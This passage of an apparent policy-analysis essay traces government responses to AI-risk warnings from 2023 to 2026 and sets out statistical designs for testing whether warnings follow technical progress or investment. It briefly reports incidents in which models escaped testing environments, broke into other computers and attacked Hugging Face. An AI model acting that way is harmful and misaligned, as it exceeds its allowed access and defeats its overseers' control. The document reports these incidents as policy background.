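| Response | Date | Days after pause letter | Days after extinction statement | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | 121 | 52 | No |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 222 | 153 | A few reporting duties |
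| Bletchley summit | 1 November 2023 | 224 | 155 | No |
| Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 9 December 2023 | 262 | 193 | Not yet |
| EU rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 864 | 795 | Yes |

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. The White House announcement stressed companies' duty to make safe products and mentioned neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. Vice-President Kamala Harris had met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, before the extinction statement was published, so that statement cannot have started the process, though the pause letter may have helped.

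President Biden's executive order of October 2023 cited the speed of AI's progress as a reason to act. It built on a risk-management framework that a federal agency had published that January, and that Congress had requested before ChatGPT existed. The order also required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share their safety test results. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that watching the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is an AI, had added to Biden's worries.

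*AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a column published in TheWrap the following week, argues that alarmism made politicians "feel compelled to do something". That may be true, but the column's evidence is mostly that the order came after the alarm.

The link between warnings and policy is clearest for the Bletchley summit. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, and his government's announcement referred to the experts who had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before the statement came out. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had also reached the White House and the European Parliament before the summit. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and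 China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it placed no duties on companies.

In the EU, all three possible causes contributed, in a fairly clear order. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. France suggested some in May 2022, and member states included them in their negotiating position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for ChatGPT to have been the reason. ChatGPT's popularity then made the subject urgent. In April 2023, the members of the European Parliament leading work on the Act answered the pause letter with their own. They shared some of its concerns but not its more alarmist claims, and promised rules for very powerful AI.

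The final Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The warnings therefore probably made the rules stricter, but legislators could act on them in 2023 only because they were already considering a bill.

China had binding rules sooner, with regulations on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023, 258 days after ChatGPT's launch. They mainly concerned what chatbots could say, along with data and security, so they are better evidence that China was responding to the product than to warnings about losing control of AI.

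Many members of the US Congress were interested in AI in 2023, but no bill was close to passing. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums with technology executives and other experts. The resulting report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the report contained little about restrictions, and that bills on election deepfakes, privacy and high-risk systems all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked him in June 2023 to hold the meetings in public, think the secrecy also contributed, because journalists and voters could not learn why the bills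 mattered.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei gave another reason for the lack of laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the worst dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures. This argument suited Anthropic, which stricter laws would have bound, but it matches Kingdon's point that a problem without a workable proposal rarely leads to a law.

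### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 California nearly enacted a strict AI law, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was considering the industry's economic importance too.

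Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for 448 days. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier, and the date depended on the election and inauguration. The announcement of the Stargate data-centre plan the next day is therefore weak evidence that investment drove the repeal.

The change of priorities was most obvious at the Paris AI summit in February. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in France, and Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. The British government complained that the text did too little on national security, so its refusal doesn't fit with a general loss of interest in AI's dangers.

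### Laws passed during the boom

Newsom signed SB 53, a replacement for SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53 requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. It does not require a means of shutting models down. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026.

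Senators also voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill did not become law.

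The White House still wanted a single national standard. Its 2026 policy framework proposed overriding state AI laws without creating new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. In the framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children, prevent electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), which mentions no aim about losing control of AI.

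### Congress in September 2026

Lawmakers had begun writing bills on dangerous AI before the September warnings. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describe the main bills.

| Bill | First public step in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July | Require audits; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
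| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Make developers keep a way to shut down advanced systems |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Ban superintelligence; pause the most advanced development until a new department sets rules |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |

Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so they had probably been working on the idea already. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan for a ban five days before Coxon resigned and introduced the bill on 23 September. By then, several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it.

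The best chance of a federal law seemed to be a bill that the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

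The talks had stalled within nineteen days of Gold's report. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election, and that Cruz said the parties still did not agree on the bill. The House was already on its election break, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said in mid-September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Public attention was still high when the talks stalled, so a loss of interest does not explain the failure.

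Democrats won control of Congress in November and have promised to regulate AI when they take over in January. AP reported in early December that there was still no consensus on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Trump can veto any bill they pass.

### From "hoax" to accord

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote on social media that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argued that laws already punished companies for dangerous products. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The next day the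 heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down.

A week later Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and make sure they don't break into other computers.
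2. An internal team tests whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's commitment to outside evaluators resembles a milder version of Amodei's first step, and its clause on break-ins reflects the summer's incidents. The warnings and incidents therefore probably influenced the text, even though Trump had dismissed the warnings 15 days before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. On Kingdon's account, a voluntary agreement may also reduce the pressure for a law, because it can make officials feel that they have dealt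 with the problem.

The administration had been much tougher with Anthropic. In June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### Competition law

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei had asked for a waiver from competition law so that companies could agree to limit the rate of AI progress. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, even with good intentions. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

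On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, the subscribers would have to show that the leaders had made an agreement, because companies may independently reach the same opinion. Even so, the lawsuit gives executives a reason to be vague about slowing down. A Justice Department promise not to prosecute would not stop private lawsuits like this one, so full protection would require an act of Congress.

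### China's response

The Chinese government objected to the essay's treatment of China. Amodei had asked for cooperation with Beijing but also for continued limits on selling it advanced chips. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Chinese officials did not dismiss the danger itself, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

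Trump and Xi Jinping were already due to meet on 24 September and discuss AI, so the essay did not cause the talks. Afterwards, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The reported agreement is close to what the 2015 letter had asked for, but it has no more legal force than the principles from Geneva.

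### What is binding

Newsom acted much faster than Congress. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, he signed two bills that legislators had introduced in early 2025. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September was a more direct response. He said government oversight was especially urgent when "AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation", according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He may also run for president in 2028 and has reasons to contrast himself with Trump. The order told officials to study several ideas, including a mandatory "kill switch". In *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Kuang (2026) contrasts this with Newsom's veto two years earlier of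 a bill with a shutdown requirement. Officials also had to consider extending the legal definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set safety standards for all AI companies and have the power to order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Officials attribute the urgency to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, and to companies' efforts to automate AI development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

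| Measure | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Binding since August 2023 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in early 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; the state is putting them into practice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
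| California's November recommendations | Not yet law |
| White House accord | Voluntary |
| Federal bills on catastrophic AI risk | None passed |

Every American law in the table was introduced as a bill before September 2026. The warnings that autumn had led to an accord, a state executive order, a set of recommendations and some new bills, but no new law on the safety of advanced models.

### Do governments act only while attention lasts?

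Policymakers have sometimes responded to warnings within days. Sunak announced his summit eight days after a famous warning, and Newsom issued his order six days after another. Politicians can make announcements this quickly because they do not need a legislature's consent.

Binding rules took much longer and often arrived when attention had moved elsewhere. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and Newsom and Hochul signed their laws later that year, when many politicians preferred to talk about AI's economic promise. In each case people had started work during an earlier period of alarm and kept going. For example, after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and they published their report in June 2025. So attention may help start work on a rule even if it fades before the rule is finished.

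Attention does not guarantee a law either. Congress passed nothing after Schumer's forums in 2023 and nothing in the weeks after Amodei's essay, although an AP-NORC poll that September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

### Does investment make governments less willing?

Governments that want AI investment have a reason not to scare off investors. AP reports that Trump sees the industry as a driver of the American stock market. Investors and executives can also lobby. According to a column in The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August 2026 and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator. They argued that it would entrench the three leading laboratories, a form of regulatory capture, but their own companies also had interests at stake.

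But investment does not seem to simply discourage regulation. California has more leading AI companies than anywhere else, yet it passed SB 53 in 2025, when worldwide private investment in AI more than doubled. Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 the year before, when investment was much lower. Congress failed to pass a law regulating AI in 2023, although total private investment in AI had fallen for two years.

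Investment may affect how strict a law is more than whether it passes. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, demands less of companies than SB 1047 did. CNA reported that in October 2026 Anthropic was also promoting a federal bill. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, though "more than other frontier labs have done".

Spending on AI can even increase the demand for regulation, because people notice the data centres it pays for. More than half of voters in the 2026 midterm elections said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. Some of those voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills rather than the risk of losing control of AI, but the Congress they helped elect will decide policy on both.

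## How to test whether warnings follow technology or money

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether AI researchers' warnings follow technical progress or investment. Among the nearest works, Swoboda and colleagues and El Louadi discuss how investment and fear of AI are related, but neither compares the dates of warnings with investment over time; Chauvet infers a cycle from three dates without a statistical test; and *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* examines how risk news affects share returns, not what prompts the warnings.

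Economists have standard methods for testing which of two time series moves first. These methods could easily give the wrong answer if applied carelessly to AI warnings, as some invented data show.

### Correlation at different lags

This table uses invented figures. The number of warnings in each quarter equals the number of technical advances in the previous quarter, and investment is $10 billion for each advance two quarters earlier. In this example, warnings and investment don't affect each other.

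| Quarter | Technical advances | Warnings | Investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 20 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion. To find out which moves first, a researcher shifts one series in time and calculates the correlation at each shift, or lag. Here warnings have a correlation of −0.13 with investment in the previous quarter, −0.30 with investment in the same quarter and exactly 1 with investment in the next quarter. The technical advances cause both, and researchers react to them faster than investors do. Someone who had no record of the advances would wrongly conclude that warnings bring in money, as the advertising hypothesis claims.

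Testing many lags also makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who checks every monthly lag from six months before to six months after runs 13 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Researchers therefore need to test only a few lags and choose them before looking at the data.

Series that grow for years are especially misleading, because almost any two of them will correlate. Comparing month-to-month changes is usually better than comparing levels, but the result can still depend on whether change is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting value. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted mentions of AI in companies' annual reports. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of reports that mentioned adopting AI rose from 13.8% to 22.5%, while the share that mentioned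 AI risk rose from 2.8% to 4.8%, before reaching 41.2% by 2025. From 2020 to 2022, mentions of risk lagged behind mentions of adoption in percentage points but grew slightly faster in proportion, by 71% against 63%.

### Granger tests

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a stricter way to use the order of events. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) describes the usual version. For AI warnings, it would have three steps:

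1. Predict each month's warnings from the warnings of earlier months.
2. Make the prediction again, adding investment in earlier months.
3. Use an F-test to check whether the second set of predictions is better by more than chance would explain.

The first step is an improvement on simple correlation, because warnings tend to come in bursts and last month's total is already a good guide to this month's. Suppose a researcher has 60 months of invented data and uses two earlier months of each series. The first model's squared errors add up to 120 and the second model's to 100. The second model has five numbers to estimate (a constant, two for past warnings and two for past investment), so

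F = [(120 − 100) / 2] / [100 / (60 − 5)] = 5.5

If investment had no predictive value, a result at least this large would turn up about 0.7% of the time. Economists would say that investment "Granger-causes" warnings, but the test shows only that investment helps predict warnings, which doesn't establish causation. In the table above, past warnings predict investment perfectly, so they would pass the test even though they cause nothing. Adding past technical advances to both models would reveal the mistake, because past warnings would no longer improve the prediction.

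Granger was aware of this. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that his original definition compared predictions made using all the information in the universe, with and without the past of the supposed cause. Nobody has such data, so researchers include what they can measure. *Re-examining Granger Causality* (2025) recommends treating the two-series test and the test with other relevant histories as complementary checks. The first can show an association over time, and the second can show whether that association remains once those histories are included.

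The most important information missing from a Granger test of AI warnings is what insiders knew and planned. Anthropic was probably already negotiating its February 2026 funding round when Amodei published his January essay. The test would count that essay as evidence that warnings predict investment, even if the essay did nothing to bring the round about. The test also misses anything that happens within one time step. Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his estimate and Amodei published his first pacing essay within five days in September 2026, so monthly data would show all three as simultaneous. Daily data would put them in order but leave most days with no warnings.

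### Interrupted time series

A researcher interested in one important event can use an interrupted time series instead. They fit a line to the data from the months before the event, extend it past the event and compare it with the data that followed.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers gave 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 warnings in the six months before a new model came out, and 22, 21, 20 and 19 in the four months after. Warnings were already increasing by one a month, so without the model we would have expected 16, 17, 18 and 19. The excess is 6, 4, 2 and 0, an average of three a month, and it disappears by the fourth month. Comparing only the averages before and after, 12.5 and 20.5, would overstate the effect as eight warnings a month.

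An interrupted time series cannot separate the effects of events that happen close together. Among the Swedish opinion articles that Bruinsma and colleagues collected, those about AI increased from January 2023. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November, and Microsoft's reported $10 billion agreement with OpenAI came in January, so the method could find the increase without showing which event caused it. The data are also thin, at 74 articles in almost 24 years, and the published chart is cumulative. Because a cumulative line can never fall, a short burst of articles and a lasting increase look alike at first.

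Comparing AI warnings with researchers' warnings about pandemics and gene editing helps with some of this, because a new chatbot should have little effect on the latter. If those warnings had also jumped in the same month, the most likely explanation would be that newspapers were publishing more warnings of all kinds.

### Nine warnings out of twelve

Long lists of warnings are hard to assemble, so people tend to argue from short ones. Suppose a historian finds 12 warnings and shows that 9 came in investment booms. That looks like support for the money hypothesis until we ask how much of the period was a boom. If booms filled 60% of it, chance alone would put about seven of the 12 warnings in booms. The probability of getting nine or more is

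P = 0.142 + 0.064 + 0.017 + 0.002 ≈ 0.23

where the four terms are the probabilities of exactly 9, 10, 11 and 12. A result that chance produces almost a quarter of the time is very weak evidence.

The answer also depends on which start and end dates the historian chooses for the booms. If the nine warnings still fall inside booms, the probability is 0.49 when booms fill 70% of the period and 0.04 when they fill 45%. The second figure would count as significant in most journals, so a historian who chooses the dates after seeing the warnings can determine whether the result is significant.

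A statistically insignificant result would not clear the companies either, because a study of 12 warnings could easily miss a real effect. If booms fill 60% of the time, at least 11 of the 12 warnings would have to fall in booms to get below the usual 5% threshold. If investment does matter and each warning has an 80% chance of falling in a boom, the study would find 11 or more only about 27% of the time. It would need between 35 and 40 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

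Those warnings also have to be independent, which is a harder condition to meet when one warning sets off others, as in September 2026.

### When progress and investment rise together

With enough warnings, a researcher could estimate the effects of progress and investment together in one regression. The trouble is that the two have mostly risen and fallen at the same time. If their correlation is 0.8, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

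1 / (1 − 0.8²) = 1 / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8

Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, about 1.67. Suppose the study would have found, with uncorrelated series, that a large funding round leads to three extra warnings, give or take two. With a correlation of 0.8, the result would be three, give or take 3.3, so the study could no longer rule out that funding has no effect. Recovering the lost precision would take about 2.8 times as much data, or more than ten times as much at a correlation of 0.95.

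The overlap makes estimates less precise without favouring either hypothesis, but measurement error can favour one of them. Investment is measured in dollars, while a progress index can change by a third when its makers revise it. Suppose that only progress affects warnings, that one unit of progress leads to one extra warning, and that 30% of the variation in the measured index is error, where a unit of progress or investment is one standard deviation of its true value. With the same correlation of 0.8, the regression would on average give 0.46 extra warnings for a unit of progress and 0.43 for a unit of investment. Investment would appear to matter almost as much as progress, although it had no effect, because it was measured more accurately. More data would not remove this error. Studies of AI warnings are likely to have this problem because progress is hard to measure.

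### The same person with and without a stake

Technical progress and investment nearly always move together, so better statistics can do little to separate their effects on warnings. Looking for cases where one changed without the other is more promising, starting with people whose financial interests changed.

Coxon is a recent example. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. He had little to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, so his resignation is hard to explain as an advertisement for the company. He also accused both companies equally, which weakens the cynical explanation that he wanted to help OpenAI by damaging Anthropic.

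A researcher using him as a test would compare how often and how strongly he warned before joining Anthropic, while he worked there and after he left. But leaving a company removes a financial interest, ends access to unreleased models and makes it easier to speak, all at the same time. People also choose when to leave, often because they have become worried, in which case losing the financial interest did not cause the worry.

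A better test would study financial changes that the person did not choose. Shares vest on a schedule fixed when an employee joins, and the ban on selling after a stock market listing ends on a known date. If employees hold back warnings for financial reasons, warnings should increase soon after these dates, even in months without technical news. If a financial interest makes people warn more, warnings should become rarer once they have sold their shares.

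A company's statements can also be compared over time. In June 2026 The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that both companies had raised the idea of an internationally coordinated slowdown within days of announcing confidential filings for share listings. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". The same article notes that OpenAI had called in 2023 for an international authority able to limit the growth of AI's capabilities. The filing can't have prompted a proposal made three years earlier, though it might explain why OpenAI repeated it that week. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was also raising money in 2023.

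### Different people after the same result

Another design compares how different people respond to the same technical event. It tests whether people with shares in AI companies warn more than people without them after an alarming result. People with shares usually also have inside knowledge, so a useful comparison needs people with both, people with only shares, people with only inside knowledge, and people with neither.

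| | Shares in an AI company | No shares |
|---|---|---|
| Inside access | Most employees of frontier labs | Outside evaluators, such as METR's staff |
| No inside access | Investors; some former employees | Most academics |

The outside evaluators should behave like the employees if knowledge prompts warnings, and like the academics if money does. The evaluators are the most informative group, but they are also the smallest, and they are atypical because people who take such jobs were usually worried already. The study should therefore compare how much each group's warnings change after the result, not just the level of warnings in each group.

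Many people signed the petition of July 2026 soon after the same incidents, but only employees could sign, so there is no comparison group without a job in the industry. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier labs at the time. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, the signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who presumably had some of the largest financial stakes. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition, which made signing it much safer than criticising an employer. A researcher could still compare signature rates between the companies. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in a business that earns most of its money from advertising, so a slowdown in AI threatens their savings less than those of Anthropic's staff.

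An anonymous survey sent to all four groups right after a major incident would be more reliable than either, because it would also reach people who keep quiet. But few people might respond, since the response rate in the largest survey of AI researchers has fallen to 10%.

### Surprises and windfalls

The most direct way to separate the hypotheses is to find technical surprises that brought no money, and money that came without new results.

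The attack on Hugging Face is the best recent example of a technical surprise, but both leading companies were already preparing to list their shares, so any warnings that followed could reflect either technology or money. Incidents at companies that aren't raising funds would make a stronger test, but there appear to be none. Less prominent results, such as a failed safety evaluation at a university, might work instead.

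Funding surges without new results are rarer, because investors usually have some reason to pay more. The best ones to study have causes outside AI. When central banks cut interest rates, investors look for riskier places to put their money, and some of it reaches AI companies regardless of what their models can do. Economists call an outside influence like this an instrument. If warnings rise in the months after a cut, even among researchers who have seen nothing new, money is the more likely cause. The method fails over longer periods, because companies spend the new money on computers, which produce new results within a year or so. Interest rates also change when the economy is in trouble, and newspapers then have less space for AI.

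A researcher also has to choose the investment series before running the test, because total private investment in AI was falling when the 2023 warnings appeared, while investment in generative AI was rising fast.

Testing the attention hypothesis requires a separate comparison of similar warnings issued at different times. Lichtenberg collected view counts for three resignation posts on X.

| Post | Date | Views |
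|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI and was much better known than Coxon. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" had the smallest audience of the three, even though it came in the month Anthropic announced its $30 billion round. So a boom alone was not enough to draw an audience. Lichtenberg thinks the public mood had changed, because polls found opposition to data centres becoming a majority in February and March 2026. He also mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones.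 The counts cover different lengths of time, and if chance decides which posts take off, three posts are far too few to test anything.

### Private messages

Readers can always suspect that a public warning was tailored to its audience. Lawsuits sometimes reveal what the same people wrote in private, and when. At the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI in Oakland in the spring of 2026, the two sides showed hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, text messages and diary entries. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

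On 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. He proposed a project so that someone other than Google would build it first. The email suggests that the worry he had expressed in public a few months earlier was at least partly sincere. He also turned that worry into a plan for an organisation within the same few lines.

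Fortune (2026) reports on private notes that support the other side. In September 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote about what it would take for him to reach $1 billion. In February 2023, Musk wrote to Altman that "the fate of civilization" was at stake. This was before GPT-4's release and before Musk registered X.AI, so neither event can have caused the alarm he expressed in the pause letter in March. However, he may already have been planning the company, and he was writing to a rival during an argument.

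At OpenAI, a technical result came before the search for billions of dollars. In emails that OpenAI published in its own defence, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told colleagues in July 2017 that they would need to increase spending on hardware exponentially every year. OpenAI says its research progress had led it to this conclusion earlier that year, while it was building an AI to play the video game Dota.

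A systematic study would take every released message from a fixed period, hide the names and dates from the coders, and record how often the writers mention danger, money or both. If private concern rises before public warnings do, the warnings are probably sincere. If people privately discuss danger mainly as something to tell investors, that would strongly support the advertising hypothesis.

The main problem is that the messages are selected. Lawyers ask for those that bear on their case, and this case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The judge did not want it to become a debate about AI's dangers. Each side then publicises the messages that help it. Executives who have seen colleagues' diaries appear in court will also write less, or more carefully, so the method will probably work worse for 2026 than for 2015.

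Laboratories may also have private evidence of danger that never leads to a warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing laboratories that each receive private signs of danger and decide whether to share them. If one shares its evidence, its rival may not believe it, suspecting it of exaggerating to slow the competition down. Both may therefore carry on even when the evidence is strong. In that case, a company's silence is weak evidence of what its researchers have found.

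### Placebo dates

Placebo dates show how close warnings would fall to product launches or funding rounds by chance, just as a placebo group in a drug trial shows how many patients would have recovered without the drug. The researcher measures how close each warning came to a launch or funding round, then repeats the measurement for thousands of dates picked at random from the same period. If the random dates come just as close, chance is enough to explain the timing of the warnings.

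The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks by June 2026. If Anthropic releases a model every five weeks, a randomly chosen day has a 40% chance of falling within a week of a launch. Of the five warnings from 2026 on the Tech Trenches list, three came within a week of a launch or a fundraising step. At least three of five random dates would fall within a week of a launch about 32% of the time, and counting fundraising steps would raise that figure. The pattern the blogger noticed is therefore close to what chance would produce.

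The random dates have to follow the same weekly and holiday patterns as the real ones. Companies seldom launch anything on a Sunday or at Christmas, and few people publish warnings then, so dates spread evenly over the calendar would make ordinary working habits look like deliberate timing. The method also cannot detect a company that deliberately times only one of its warnings.

### Biologists in 1974

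AI offers so few independent cases that it makes sense to look at other technologies. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules.

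The timing fits the technology hypothesis very well. At a meeting in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described experiments in which he and Stanley Cohen got bacteria to copy recombinant DNA, and the scientists there voted to raise the alarm. No company was built on the technique until Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, 21 months after the letter asking for a pause. So researchers can ask for a pause in their own work when no company stands to gain, which weakens any claim that such requests are always commercial.

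Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, and Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November, so their views could also be compared before and after they acquired a commercial interest. The science changed during the same years, though, which would confound the comparison. The feared accidents did not happen, and biologists with no company to protect became less worried too. James Watson, another signatory, came to regret the letter.

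The analogy with AI has other limits. The biologists had no shares, but they had careers and grants, and they hoped that acting first would keep politicians from writing the rules. A pause delayed their experiments by a few months, whereas a frontier lab that stops alone may lose its customers. Most of the biologists' work depended on public money, so the government could enforce the rules by threatening to withdraw it. The episode is good evidence that money is not necessary for a warning, but not of what happens once large sums are involved.

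### Nanotechnology around 2000

Nanotechnology allows almost the opposite test, because it attracted plenty of new money but made little progress towards the machines people feared. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. About two months later, Bill Joy's article in *Wired* brought the warning to its widest audience.

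On those dates alone, the warning followed the money, but Joy traced his alarm to 1998, and Drexler's book was already 14 years old. Later events fit the money hypothesis even less. American government spending on the initiative rose from about $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010, while warnings of grey goo faded. Drexler played the danger down in 2004, arguing that nanotechnology did not need self-copying machines.

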